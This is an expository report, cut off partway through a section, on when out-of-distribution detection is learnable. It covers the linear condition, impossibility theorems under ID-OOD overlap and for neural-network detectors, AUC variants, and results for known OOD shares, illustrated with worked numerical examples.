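# When Out-of-Distribution Detection Can Be Learned: Conditions, Impossibility Theorems and Guarantees

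## The detection problem and what it means to learn it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input is not the kind of data a machine learning model was trained on. For example, a classifier trained on labelled images of handwritten digits has ten possible answers, 0 to 9. If someone gives it a handwritten letter B, it will still answer with a digit, quite possibly an 8. An OOD detector adds an eleventh answer, "none of these", which it should give for the letter B, a musical note or a coffee stain, but seldom for a digit. This is hard to learn because the training set contains no letters, notes or stains.

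The same thing happens in more serious settings, such as when a self-driving car encounters new driving conditions or a medical-image classifier receives images from a hospital with different protocols (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025, *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*). A system that flags such inputs can at least abstain from making a prediction.

Many out-of-distribution detectors do well on benchmarks, but for some years it was an open question in learning theory whether a detector could come with a guarantee. Fang, Li and colleagues gave a first general treatment in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and extended it to a second measure of performance in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). Many of their results are negative. Garov and Chaudhuri then revisited the definitions and found that some of the negative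 results become positive under a weaker notion of success.

### Distributions, domains and errors

Inputs are points x in a feature space, for instance images written as lists of pixel values. In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the training sample, and each ID input has one of K labels (K = 10 for the digits). Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from another distribution, absent from training. A detector does not need to distinguish between kinds of OOD data, so Fang and colleagues put them all in one extra class, labeled K + 1. The test data contain both ID and OOD inputs, in proportions 1 − α and α. The OOD share α is usually unknown beforehand.

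A domain is a pair of distributions, one ID and one OOD, such as digits from a particular group of writers and capital letters from the same group. A domain space is the set of domains on which an algorithm must succeed. The learner is given this set but not told which domain in it is the true one. Fang and colleagues count α as part of the domain, so the same pair at α = 0.1 and at α = 0.5 makes two domains, which matters for one of their theorems below. A hypothesis space H is the set of detectors the algorithm may choose from, such as the functions a neural network of a given architecture can compute.

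To score a detector h, one needs a loss, a number that is zero for a correct answer and positive for a wrong one. In the simplest version, the 0–1 loss, every mistake costs 1. The ID error Rᵢₙ(h) is the expected loss on ID data, and it includes both false alarms and digits that h mistakes for other digits. The OOD error Rₒᵤₜ(h) is the expected loss on OOD data, where the only right answer is K + 1. The total risk weighs them by their shares:

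R(h, α) = (1 − α) Rᵢₙ(h) + α Rₒᵤₜ(h)

The weighting by OOD share, α, can change which detector has the lower total risk. In an example made up for this report, a lenient detector has an ID error of 4% and an OOD error of 30%, while a strict one has 12% and 5%. At α = 0.1, the lenient detector has the lower total risk, 6.6% against 11.3%. At α = 0.5, the strict detector does, with 8.5% against 17%. Their risks are equal at an α of about 0.24.

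Many practical detectors produce a score and leave it to the user to set a threshold. For these, Fang and colleagues work with ranking functions r, where a higher value means "more likely ID", and measure them by the AUC (short for "area under the curve"). It is the probability that a random ID input x ranks above a random OOD input x′, with ties counting half:

AUC(r) = P[r(x) > r(x′)] + ½ P[r(x) = r(x′)]

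If three digits score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two letters score 0.5 and 0.4, the digit scores higher in four of the six digit-letter pairs and ties in one, so the AUC is 4.5/6 = 0.75 (own arithmetic). A score that is the same for every input has an AUC of 0.5. The OOD share does not enter the formula, which is a large part of the AUC's appeal. However, even when the AUC is 1, a threshold still has to be found.

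The support of a distribution is the set of points whose every neighbourhood has positive probability. For the uniform distribution on [0, 1], the support is the whole interval, endpoints included, even though each single point has probability zero. The supports of the uniform distributions on [0, 1] and [1, 2] are not disjoint because they share the point 1, but a detector can still separate the two distributions without error because that point has probability zero under both. Overlap is a stronger property than having supports that share a point. ID and OOD data overlap if there is a region of non-zero measure in which both have positive density.

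The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a class of binary functions is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Detectors on a line that accept everything below some threshold t have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but can never accept the higher of two points and flag the lower. Detectors that accept an interval have VC dimension 2. When there are several ID classes, Fang and colleagues merge them into one before computing the dimension.

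### Ordinary PAC learning, and what is missing here

The usual framework for guarantees of this sort is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, a PAC guarantee gives a sample size at which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a function whose error is within ε of the best in the hypothesis space. The guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that the same sample size must work for every distribution from which the data might come. In binary classification, a finite VC dimension is both necessary and sufficient for such a guarantee. It is sufficient because, when the sample is large, the error rate on the sample is likely to be close to the true error rate for all functions in the class at once, so the algorithm can choose the function with the lowest error on the sample.

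In OOD detection this mechanism covers only half of the task, because the training sample can be used to estimate the ID error but not the OOD error, and the algorithm is judged on both. Garov and Chaudhuri compare the set-up to ordinary PAC learning with all the examples of one label removed before training. With a single ID class, a detector that accepts everything makes no mistakes on any training sample, however large. Two domains with the same ID distribution also produce training samples with the same distribution, so whatever detector the algorithm returns has to work for both.

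Prior knowledge about the domain space must make up for the missing examples. Fang and colleagues show that no distribution-free theory is possible here, because no algorithm succeeds on the set of all domains once H offers a real choice between accepting and flagging. They therefore ask which combinations of a domain space and a hypothesis space allow learning.

### Learnability as a formula

Fang and colleagues call OOD detection learnable, for a given domain space and hypothesis space H, if there are an algorithm A and a sequence ε(n) that decreases to zero as n grows, such that for every domain in the space

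E[ R(A(S), α) − inf{R(h, α) : h ∈ H} ] ≤ ε(n)

Here S is a sample of n labelled ID examples, A(S) is the detector that the algorithm returns for S, and E is the average over all possible samples. The condition means that, whichever domain is the true one, the returned detector's total risk is on average at most ε(n) above the lowest possible in H, and this gap approaches zero as n grows.

The infimum in the formula is the lowest risk that someone who knew both distributions and the OOD share could approach by choosing a detector from H. Learnability is therefore relative to H. If H contains a single detector, the left side is zero from the start, however bad that detector is. The sequence ε(n), however, must not depend on the domain. An algorithm that approaches the infimum on every domain still does not qualify if the amount of data it needs grows without bound as the domains get harder.

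The formula bounds the average excess risk, whereas PAC learning uses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The two criteria are equivalent when the loss is bounded, as it always is with finitely many labels. In one direction, Markov's inequality bounds the probability that the excess risk reaches ε by ε(n)/ε, which is at most δ once ε(n) falls to ε·δ. With ε(n) = 1/√n, a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, 40,000 examples are enough (own arithmetic). In the other direction, if the excess risk is at most ε except with probability δ, its average is at most ε plus a constant times δ, and both terms can go to zero together. If α is 0 in every domain, the definition reduces to ordinary agnostic PAC learning, which does not assume that H contains a perfect function.

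The definition for rankings has the same form, with the highest AUC available in the space of ranking functions replacing the lowest risk. The gap between that AUC and the AUC of the returned function must go to zero at a common rate.

### Every OOD share at once

The formula constrains the algorithm only at the OOD shares that occur in the domain space. Fang and colleagues regard this as a core difficulty, because the training data contain no information about α, which could take any value from 0 up to 1 in deployment. They therefore define strong learnability, which requires the same algorithm, with the same sequence ε(n), to satisfy the inequality for every α from 0 to 1 inclusive, on every domain. If a problem is strongly learnable, the returned detector is close to the best on ID data (α = 0), on OOD data (α = 1) and on every mixture in between. Fang and colleagues later use this requirement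 to derive the linear condition, a necessary condition for learning.

Fang and colleagues call a domain space "priori-unknown" if, whenever it contains a pair of distributions at one OOD share α, it also contains the same pair at every other α from 0 up to but not including 1. They prove in their first theorem that learnability and strong learnability are equivalent in such a space, even though strong learnability looks much more demanding.

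One direction is immediate, because an algorithm that succeeds at every α also succeeds at the true α. For the other direction, varying α for a fixed pair of distributions gives mixtures that all belong to the space, so the algorithm must succeed on each of them at the common rate ε(n). The training sample comes from the ID distribution alone, so it is the same for all of these mixtures. The algorithm therefore cannot adapt its answer to α, and the same answer must be good for every α below 1. The remaining case, α = 1, where the test data contain no ID inputs, follows by taking a limit. As α approaches 1, the average risk of the returned detector approaches its average OOD error, and the lowest total risk in H approaches the lowest OOD error in H. The second limit holds because the lowest total risk is never below α times the lowest OOD error, and any detector with nearly the lowest OOD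 error has a total risk close to that value once α is close to 1. The inequality that defines success therefore also holds at α = 1.

It also follows that detection is strongly learnable in a domain space exactly when it is learnable in the larger space formed by adding all the missing shares. Fang and colleagues can therefore consider only closed spaces without losing generality, and they then use "learnable" for both notions. AUC does not need this distinction because it does not depend on α.

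### Uniform and non-uniform learnability

Garov and Chaudhuri start from a somewhat different definition. They ignore the class labels, use the 0–1 loss and fix α in advance at a value strictly between 0 and 1 that the learner knows. The learner draws ID examples one at a time. Detection is uniformly learnable if a single algorithm, on every domain, draws at most N(ε, δ) examples and returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a detector whose total risk is within ε of the lowest in H. The bound N(ε, δ) must be the same for all domains. Apart from the treatment of α, this is Fang and colleagues' definition in PAC form.

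Non-uniform learnability does not require the common bound N(ε, δ). The algorithm must still stop with probability 1 and return a good detector, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the domain and have no upper limit across domains. Because the domain is unknown, the algorithm itself must determine when it has enough examples.

A problem can be non-uniformly learnable without being uniformly learnable, as a small example shows (own arithmetic). Suppose the ID data are serial numbers drawn uniformly from a list of m different whole numbers, and the OOD data are any other whole numbers. The learner knows neither m nor the list. If it accepts only the numbers it has seen, the OOD error is zero and the ID error is the share of the list it has not yet seen, which averages about e^(−n/m) after n draws. Getting this down to 5% takes roughly 3m draws, so 300 for a list of a hundred and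 three million for a list of a million. No fixed sample size is enough for every m, and accepting unseen numbers would let OOD numbers through. But the learner can keep drawing, use fresh examples to test how often new numbers still appear, and stop once they are rare enough. If it makes each test stricter than the last, the chance of ever stopping too early stays below δ.

Any problem that is uniformly learnable is also non-uniformly learnable, so a proof that even non-uniform learning is impossible is a stronger negative result than one that rules out only uniform learning. A proof of non-uniform learnability is less useful to practitioners than a proof of uniform learnability, because they cannot use it to determine in advance how much data to collect.

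### Realizability, and whether it helps to know α

Realizability is the assumption that a perfect detector is available. Fang and colleagues define this to mean that, for every domain, H contains a detector with a total risk of exactly zero. The version for rankings requires a ranking function with an AUC of 1 for every domain. With several ID classes, zero risk is a strong requirement because it also rules out any confusion among those classes. A handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9 is enough to violate it.

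Garov and Chaudhuri require only that the infimum of the risk over H be zero, so H may contain detectors with risk arbitrarily close to zero but none that reaches it. Realizability holds if the supports of the ID and OOD data are disjoint and H allows every subset of the feature space as an acceptance region. It fails for every H if the ID and OOD data overlap, because no detector can classify all the data correctly in a region where both occur.

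Garov and Chaudhuri prove that, under realizability, knowing α makes no difference to either uniform or non-uniform learnability. Suppose an algorithm succeeds at one known α. The best possible risk is zero, so with enough data the algorithm can push the total risk below any η > 0. The total risk is the sum of (1 − α)Rᵢₙ and αRₒᵤₜ, neither of which can be negative, so each is also below η. Setting η to ε times the smaller of α and 1 − α therefore puts both the ID error and the OOD error below ε. Every weighted average of the two is then below ε as well, whatever share of the inputs is OOD when the detector is used. (The printed proof divides ε by the smaller of the two numbers instead of multiplying, but the argument holds with this corrected.) The algorithm does have to meet a stricter tolerance, which for ε = 0.05 and α = 0.1 is a total risk of 0.005 (own arithmetic).

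Without realizability the argument fails, because a total risk close to the lowest possible no longer forces both errors to be small. Suppose ID and OOD data overlap completely, both uniform on [0, 1] (the arithmetic is again this report's own). A detector that accepts a fraction p of the interval has an ID error of 1 − p and an OOD error of p. The lowest risk is 0.1 both at α = 0.1, where it is best to accept everything, and at α = 0.9, where it is best to flag everything. A learner that is given α can choose correctly without any data. Otherwise it must settle on some p, and its risk exceeds the lowest by 0.8(1 − p) if α is 0.1 and by 0.8p if α is 0.9. For any p, at least one of these excesses is 0.4 or more, and more training data will not reduce it, so the algorithm essentially has to guess α, as Garov and Chaudhuri put it.

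They concentrate on the realizable case, where their definitions are thus as permissive as those of Fang and colleagues. Their definitions are more permissive wherever ID and OOD data overlap.

Garov and Chaudhuri also state that under realizability the choice of hypothesis space does not matter, and they let H be the set of all subsets of the feature space. They prove that what is learnable in some H is also learnable in this largest space, but the converse can fail. Suppose all ID data sit at the point 0, and all OOD data sit at 1 in one domain and at 2 in another. Let H contain just two detectors, one that accepts 0 and 1 and one that accepts 0 and 2. Each domain has a perfect detector in H, so realizability holds, but the training sample contains only zeros, so the learner cannot tell which detector to choose. If H instead contains all subsets, the learner can accept only 0, which is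 correct in both domains. Positive results in the largest space therefore do not automatically apply to a smaller set of detectors, such as those that a particular neural network can represent.

### The domain spaces

Most of the theorems concern one of five domain spaces that Fang and colleagues introduced, all of them closed under changes of α.

- The single-distribution space contains one ID distribution with one OOD distribution, at every OOD share.
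- The total space contains all domains.
- The separate space contains all domains in which the supports of the ID and OOD data are disjoint.
- A finite-ID-distribution space contains only finitely many different ID distributions, though each may occur with any number of OOD distributions.
- A density-based space contains domains for which an equal mixture of ID and OOD data has a density between 1/b and b, for a fixed constant b, throughout the support of a fixed measure μ.

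The single-distribution space is mainly a test case, since a learner that knows the space already knows everything except α. Fang and colleagues motivate the separate space with ID and OOD images that differ clearly in both content and style. The finite-ID-distribution space reflects researchers' use of a limited number of ID datasets, such as MNIST (handwritten digits) or ImageNet (photographs). It seems to describe the development of detectors better than their deployment, where the ID distribution may not belong to any known finite set. In the density-based space, the bounds ensure that ID and OOD data together cover the whole support of μ without concentrating too heavily in any part of it.

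Garov and Chaudhuri start with the separate space and narrow it by adding assumptions about, for example, the distance between the supports or the smoothness of the densities.

### From many classes to one

A digit reader with a detector must flag inputs that are not digits and name the digit otherwise. With K = 1, only the flagging remains, and the literature calls this one-class novelty detection. With several classes, it also calls the problem open-set recognition or open-set learning. Most of the theory is simpler for one class, so it would help if the multi-class problem could be split into detection and classification. The natural way to do this is to have a binary detector first decide whether an input is ID. If it is, an ordinary classifier assigns one of the K labels; otherwise the answer is K + 1. Fang and colleagues build some of their hypothesis spaces this way.

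Garov and Chaudhuri prove that the problem can be split into detection and classification when the ID and OOD supports are disjoint. If detection without labels is uniformly learnable and classification of the ID data is learnable in the ordinary sense, then the combined problem is uniformly learnable. The same holds for the non-uniform version. The proof runs both learners with tolerance ε/2 and failure probability δ/2. The combined answer is wrong only if the detector errs or the classifier errs on an ID input, so the total risk is at most the detector's risk plus 1 − α times the classifier's error. With disjoint supports, an ideal detector has zero risk, so the lowest possible combined risk is 1 − α times the lowest possible classification error. Each learner adds at most ε/2 to that minimum.

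The converse of the theorem does not hold. Even if the combined problem is learnable, detection without labels may not be, because the training labels might reveal where the OOD data lie, and a learner without labels would lack that information.

When ID and OOD data overlap, separating detection from classification can lead to a suboptimal rule. In an example from Garov and Chaudhuri, two equally likely ID classes and the OOD data are all uniform on [0, 1], and the OOD share α is 0.4. The best detector for the binary question accepts everything, since 60% of the data at each point are ID. The classifier must then guess between two indistinguishable classes and is right half the time, so the total risk is 0.7. Flagging everything as OOD would give a total risk of 0.6. The two-step rule compares the OOD share of 0.4 with the combined ID share of 0.6, whereas the best rule compares it with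 the 0.3 share of each class.

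## The necessary condition, and how overlap breaks it

A learner that does not know the OOD share α must return one detector that is good at every share, and such a detector may not exist. In 2022, Fang and colleagues used this difficulty to formulate a necessary condition for learnability, from which they derived their first impossibility theorems. The 2024 extension adds a counterpart for the AUC.

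### The linear condition

A domain space and a hypothesis space H satisfy the linear condition if, for every domain in the space and every α from 0 up to but not including 1,

inf R(h, α) = (1 − α) inf Rᵢₙ(h) + α inf Rₒᵤₜ(h)

where each infimum runs over all detectors h in H. The left side is the lowest total risk that a single detector can approach. The right side combines the lowest ID error with the lowest OOD error, and these may belong to two different detectors.

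The left side is always at least as large as the right. Any detector has an ID error of at least inf Rᵢₙ and an OOD error of at least inf Rₒᵤₜ, so its total risk, and therefore the infimum of that risk, is at least the weighted sum on the right. The condition fails only when the left side is strictly larger, which happens when no detector in H can get arbitrarily close to both minimum errors at once.

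Suppose H contains only the lenient and the strict detector from the earlier example, with ID errors of 4% and 12% and OOD errors of 30% and 5% (own arithmetic). The lowest ID error is 4% and the lowest OOD error is 5%, so at α = 0.5 their weighted sum is 4.5%. The lowest total risk either detector can achieve is 8.5%, which is 4 percentage points higher. This gap is widest, at about 6.1 points, when α is about 0.24 and the two detectors have the same total risk.

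A single detector's total risk, plotted against α, is a straight line from its ID error at α = 0 to its OOD error at α = 1. The lowest total risk at each α is the minimum over all detectors' lines, so its graph is concave and lies on or above the straight line between its endpoints. The linear condition requires the graph to be that straight line.

### Why a successful learner must satisfy it

The proof is short. Suppose an algorithm learns OOD detection in a domain space that is closed under changes of α. Let aₙ be the average ID error of the detector it returns after n examples, and bₙ the average OOD error. Neither number depends on α, because the training sample contains ID data only. In a closed space a successful algorithm also succeeds at α = 0 and at α = 1, so aₙ ≤ inf Rᵢₙ + ε(n) and bₙ ≤ inf Rₒᵤₜ + ε(n). Weighting the two inequalities gives

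(1 − α) aₙ + α bₙ ≤ (1 − α) inf Rᵢₙ + α inf Rₒᵤₜ + ε(n)

The left side is the average total risk of detectors in H, so it is at least inf R(h, α). The gap in the linear condition is therefore at most ε(n) for every n, and since ε(n) goes to zero, the gap is zero.

By the same inequality, if the condition fails with a gap of g at some α, then for any algorithm and any sample size, either the average ID error or the average OOD error exceeds its minimum by at least g. With the lenient and strict detectors, always returning the lenient one raises OOD error by 25 points, and always returning the strict one raises ID error by 8 points. The best an algorithm can do is return the lenient detector for about 24% of samples, which leaves both errors about 6.1 points above their minimums, exactly the widest gap (own arithmetic).

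Fang and colleagues also prove a more general version for test data that mix several OOD distributions with one ID distribution. The lowest total risk must then be linear in all the shares together. This can fail even where the simple condition holds. Suppose all ID data sit at 0, half of the OOD data sit at 1 and half at 2, and H contains only two detectors, one accepting 0 and 1 and the other accepting 0 and 2 (own arithmetic). Both detectors have an ID error of zero and an OOD error of ½, so the lowest total risk is α/2 and the simple condition holds. But each half of the OOD data has a perfect detector, so the general version requires a lowest total risk of zero and therefore fails. The compatibility condition extends this idea by requiring one detector that suits every possible OOD distribution.

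### Sufficient for one domain, without any learning

Fang and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that the linear condition is also sufficient when the domain space contains a single pair of distributions at every OOD share. Their proof first shows that the condition guarantees a detector that is nearly best on both ID and OOD data. At α = 0.5, some detector has a total risk within ε of the lowest. By the linear condition, half its excess ID error plus half its excess OOD error is at most ε. Neither excess is negative, so each is at most 2ε.

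So for every n there is a detector hₙ whose ID and OOD errors are each within 2/n of their minimum. The algorithm in the proof returns hₙ when given n examples. Its excess risk is at most 2/n at every α, so it meets the definition of learnability.

However, this algorithm uses only the number of examples, not their content. This works because the learner already knows both distributions, so the theorem doesn't show how to learn from data. The theorem's negative half is more informative because it shows that where the linear condition fails, even complete knowledge of the ID and OOD distributions is not enough to choose the best detector, since that choice still depends on α.

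### What goes wrong in an overlap

Overlap between ID and OOD data is the simplest way to break the condition. According to Lemma 1 of Fang and colleagues, the linear condition fails if some domain has overlap and H can bring the ID error and the OOD error, each taken separately, arbitrarily close to zero. The second requirement is weak. With one ID class, it is enough for H to contain a detector that accepts everything, which has no ID error, and one that flags everything, which has no OOD error.

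To prove the lemma, consider the points at which the ID density and the OOD density are both at least 1/m. As m grows, these sets fill up the whole overlap, which has positive measure, so for some m the set has a positive measure M. At each of its points a detector either accepts or flags. Under the 0–1 loss, accepting contributes at least α/m to the density of errors there, and flagging contributes at least (1 − α)/m. Every detector therefore has a total risk of at least

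min(α, 1 − α) · M/m

which is positive whenever α lies strictly between 0 and 1. The weighted sum of the two lowest errors is zero, so the two sides of the linear condition differ. Other losses only change the constant.

Suppose the ID data is uniform on [0, 2], the OOD data is uniform on [1, 3], and any detector is allowed. Half of each distribution falls in the overlap [1, 2]. A sensible detector accepts everything below 1 and flags everything above 2. If it accepts a fraction a of the overlap, its ID error is (1 − a)/2 and its OOD error is a/2. It should flag the whole overlap when α is above 0.5 and accept all of it when α is below 0.5, so the lowest total risk is min(α, 1 − α)/2 (own arithmetic).

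| Fraction of the overlap accepted | Total risk at α = 0.1 | Total risk at α = 0.5 | Total risk at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Lowest possible | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The excess over the lowest possible risk is 0.4a at α = 0.9 and 0.4(1 − a) at α = 0.1. These add up to 0.4, so the excess is at least 0.2 at one of the two values of α, whatever the sample size. If a varies from sample to sample, the same argument applies to its average.

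The condition can hold despite overlap if H is narrow enough. Suppose H contains only detectors that flag everything above 1. The lowest ID error in H is then ½ and the lowest OOD error is zero, and the detector that accepts exactly the points up to 1 achieves both. Detection is now learnable for this pair of distributions, but at α = 0.1 that detector has a total risk of 0.45, while an unrestricted detector could have achieved 0.05 (own arithmetic).

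Learnability is a yes-or-no property, so it does not reflect the size of the overlap. If two uniform distributions of length 2 share an interval of width w, any detector has an excess risk of at least 0.2w at either α = 0.1 or α = 0.9 (own arithmetic). For w = 0.02 that is 0.004, which few users would notice, but detection is unlearnable both there and at w = 1.

Overlapping classes are a much smaller obstacle in ordinary binary classification. They also raise the lowest possible risk, but the training sample contains both labels in their true proportions, so the learner can find out which label is more common in each region.

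### From one overlapping domain to an impossibility theorem

Because the total space contains every domain, including the overlapping ones, OOD detection is not learnable in it unless all detectors in H agree on which points to accept and which to flag (Theorem 4 of Fang and colleagues). If two detectors disagree, the first accepts some point x that the second flags. In one domain of the total space, all ID and OOD data lie at x, and the ID data have the label that the first detector gives x. There, the first detector has no ID error and the second has no OOD error, but the ID and OOD data overlap completely, so the linear condition fails by Lemma 1.

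The proof needs only this one pair of distributions, which is an odd case because nobody would expect a detector to tell identical data apart. The theorem's strength is its breadth. It applies to almost every hypothesis space, however small, so a finite VC dimension is not enough to make detection learnable.

Excluding only the absurd cases does not avoid the problem in the setting of Fang and colleagues' Theorem 18, which covers detectors built from neural networks when there is one ID class. If a domain space is closed under changes of α and contains even one overlapping domain, of whatever shape, then detection is not learnable in that space for these detectors.

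The theorem covers two designs. In the first, a fully connected network has one output for "ID" and one for "OOD", and the larger output determines the label. In the second, the detector computes a score from the network's outputs and classifies an input as ID if the score reaches a threshold. The scores include the largest softmax probability, a temperature-scaled variant of it, and an energy score. Softmax converts the outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1.

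Any network of this kind can be made to give the same outputs for every input by setting all weights in its last layer to zero. The outputs then depend only on the biases (the constants added at the end), which can be chosen so that the detector accepts everything or flags everything. For a softmax score with ten outputs and a threshold of 0.5, ten equal biases give a score of 0.1, so the detector flags every input. Raising one bias to 5 and leaving the others at 0 gives a score of about 0.94, so the detector accepts every input (own arithmetic). Each error can therefore be zero separately, as Lemma 1 requires. A larger network or a different activation function does not change this.

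How often the theorem applies in practice depends on how often real ID and OOD data overlap. Fang and colleagues suggest that the two may overlap in some near-OOD tasks, where ID and OOD data resemble each other.

### Several overlapping ID classes

With more than one ID class, Lemma 1 may no longer apply. If the ID classes overlap, no detector can classify every ID input correctly, so the lowest possible ID error is above zero, which violates one of the lemma's requirements. Fang and colleagues therefore conjecture that detection is learnable in some special cases with several ID classes, even when ID and OOD data overlap and the detectors are neural networks.

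A small example shows that such cases exist, although the choice of loss matters (own arithmetic). Suppose two equally common ID classes and the OOD data are all uniform on [0, 1]. The loss is 1 for confusing the two ID classes, 1 for accepting an OOD input, and 0.5 for flagging an ID input. Either class label is wrong for half of the ID data, so assigning one gives an average loss of 0.5, the same as flagging. A detector that flags everything therefore has the lowest possible ID error, 0.5, and an OOD error of zero. The linear condition holds, and by Theorem 2 detection is learnable for this pair of distributions, with a learner that flags everything.

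With the 0–1 loss and all detectors allowed, there are no such exceptions. At any point in the overlap, flagging an ID input as OOD is wrong, while predicting the most common of the K ID classes at that point is right at least 1/K of the time. The detector with the lowest ID error therefore predicts a class there, while the detector with the lowest OOD error flags the input. The same argument holds for any loss that penalizes confusing two ID classes no more than flagging an ID input. Fang and colleagues assume this in some of their positive results. Under such a loss, exceptions can arise only from restrictions on H.

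### The same problem for rankings

The AUC does not depend on α, so it avoids part of the difficulty. In the earlier example, with ID data on [0, 2] and OOD data on [1, 3], the AUC is highest when points below 1 rank highest, points in the overlap tie in the middle, and points above 2 rank lowest. An ID input then outranks an OOD input unless both fall in the overlap, which happens a quarter of the time and produces a tie that counts as half. This gives an AUC of 0.875 whatever the OOD share (own arithmetic). A learner designed for this pair of distributions alone can return this ranking without any data.

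The trouble starts when the same ID distribution may occur with two different OOD distributions, Q₁ and Q₂. The AUC of a fixed ranking against a mixture of the two is the weighted average of its AUCs against each. The highest AUC against the mixture therefore cannot exceed the weighted average of the two highest AUCs. The linear condition for AUC requires the two to be equal for every weight λ:

sup AUC(r; λQ₁ + (1 − λ)Q₂) = λ sup AUC(r; Q₁) + (1 − λ) sup AUC(r; Q₂)

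The ID distribution is the same throughout, and each supremum is over all ranking functions r available to the algorithm. Fang and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that this condition is necessary. The training sample is the same whether the OOD data come from Q₁ or Q₂, so a successful learner returns rankings whose average AUC approaches the highest possible value against each. Their average AUC against the mixture then approaches the right side of the formula. Since this average cannot exceed the left side, the two sides must be equal.

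This condition is weaker than the corresponding one for risk. With a single OOD distribution, the formula reduces to an identity, so one overlapping domain cannot violate it. Fang and colleagues accept that their AUC theory is less complete for this reason and leave a stronger necessary condition to future work.

By Lemma 2, the condition fails when two OOD distributions, Q₁ and Q₂, each overlap with some ID data that the other does not, and the available rankings include (or come arbitrarily close to) the best possible ranking against each. The best ranking orders points by the ratio of ID density to OOD density. Against Q₁, it puts points that only Q₁ shares with the ID data below points that only Q₂ shares. Against Q₂, it reverses that order, so no single ranking can be best against both.

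Suppose the ID data stay on [0, 2] and the OOD data are uniform on either [1, 3] or [−1, 1] (own arithmetic). The highest possible AUC is 0.875 in each case. An equal mixture of the two cases spreads the OOD data evenly over [−1, 3], and the best ranking against it puts all of [0, 2] above the rest. Half of the OOD data fall inside [0, 2], where this ranking does no better than chance, so its AUC is 0.75. This is also the highest average AUC that any single ranking can reach over the two cases, so every ranking falls at least 0.125 short of the best AUC in at least one of them.

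Theorem 6 is an impossibility result for the total space with an even simpler construction. It applies whenever the available rankings include one that puts some point x above another point x′ and one that does the opposite. Let half of the ID data sit at x and half at x′, and let the OOD data sit entirely at x in one domain and entirely at x′ in the other. An example is a reader trained on zeros and ones that later encounters either the capital letter O or the lower-case letter l, written exactly like those digits. Ranking the round shapes lower gives an AUC of 0.75 if the letter is O and 0.25 if it is l. Ranking the strokes lower reverses these values, and a tie gives 0.5 in both cases. The learner therefore falls at least 0.25 short of the best AUC in one of the domains (own arithmetic), because it can't tell from its training set of zeros and ones which letter will come.

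Theorem 19 of Fang and colleagues gives a similar result for rankings computed by neural networks. It assumes that the ID distribution is discrete and that the OOD data sit at one point in one domain and at another point in a second domain, with both points also occurring in the ID data. Detection is then not learnable under AUC if the networks can rank any chosen point strictly below all others, as sufficiently wide ones can. Theorem 19 is narrower than Theorem 18, which needs one overlapping domain of any shape. The unavoidable loss in AUC can also be small, for example 0.005 if each of the two points accounts for 1% of the ID data (own arithmetic).

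Under total risk, the weight given to ID data against OOD data in the overlap depends on α, which is unknown. AUC does not depend on α, so that weight no longer matters, but the location of the OOD data is still unknown.

### If the learner knows α

Garov and Chaudhuri reply that the impossibility of learning under overlap depends on the learner having to guess α. They consider it practically impossible to learn for every α at once without realizability, except under unrealistic assumptions. But they state that detection is possible for some domain spaces with overlap if α is fixed and the learner knows it.

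They do not work out an example, but here is one in which the learner uses its data (the arithmetic is this report's own). Let the ID data be uniform on [t, t + 2] and the OOD data uniform on [t + 1, t + 3], where t is an unknown real number and α is known to be 0.9. The best detector accepts only the points from t to t + 1 and has a total risk of 0.05. The learner can estimate t by its smallest training example, s, and accept the interval from s to s + 1. With n examples, s exceeds t by 2/(n + 1) on average, and the excess risk averages at most 0.9/(n + 1), or 0.009 with 99 examples. This bound holds for every t, so detection is uniformly learnable. If α were unknown and could be either 0.1 or 0.9, the learner's excess risk would be at least 0.2 for one of those values, even if t were known.

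Even when α is known, overlap keeps the best achievable risk above zero. In the example, the learned detector flags nearly all OOD data but also half of the ID data. If α is known to be 0.1, the best detector instead treats points in the overlap as ID and misses half of the OOD data. Garov and Chaudhuri doubt that it makes much sense to predict which distribution a point in the overlap came from, since the answer is random even for someone who knows both distributions.

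Knowing α does not help either when the position of the OOD data is uncertain. Suppose the ID data are uniform on [0, 2], the OOD data are uniform on either [0, 1] or [1, 2], and the learner knows that α is 0.5. In each case, flagging the half that contains the OOD data gives the lowest total risk, 0.25. But the training samples look the same in both cases, so the learner cannot tell which half to flag. Any detector's risks in the two cases add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, twice the lowest possible value (own arithmetic).

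## Why disjoint supports are not enough

Overlap between the ID and OOD supports can make detection unlearnable, but excluding it does not guarantee that detection is learnable. In the separate space, the two supports are disjoint, as they are for digits and musical notes. Every domain in this space has a perfect detector, so it no longer matters that α is unknown. However, a finite VC dimension, which is enough for learning in ordinary binary classification, is not enough here.

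Disjoint supports do not guarantee that OOD detection can be learned, for two independent reasons. A hypothesis space of finite VC dimension is too small to contain all the detectors that the separate space requires. Even when the hypothesis space does contain them, a finite sample of ID data is not enough to choose between them.

### Too few detectors

Fang and colleagues prove in Theorem 5 that detection is not learnable in the separate space under three assumptions about the hypothesis space H:

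- For every input, H contains at least one detector that flags it.
- H has a finite VC dimension when all ID classes count as one.
- There is no finite limit on the number of inputs that a detector in H can accept.

These assumptions are mild, since a neural network can flag every input or accept every input, and networks with the usual activation functions generally have a finite VC dimension. The theorem therefore covers most practical detectors, unless the input space is finite.

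Detectors that accept an interval on a line satisfy all three assumptions. Suppose half of the ID data sit at 0 and half at 2, and all OOD data sit at 1. One interval accepts both ID points and another rejects the OOD point, so the lowest ID error and the lowest OOD error are both zero. But any interval that contains 0 and 2 also contains 1. The detector can accept all three points, for a total risk of α, or reject the OOD point and one ID point, for a total risk of (1 − α)/2. At α = 0.5 the lowest total risk is 0.25 (own arithmetic), so the linear condition fails even though the ID and OOD supports are disjoint.

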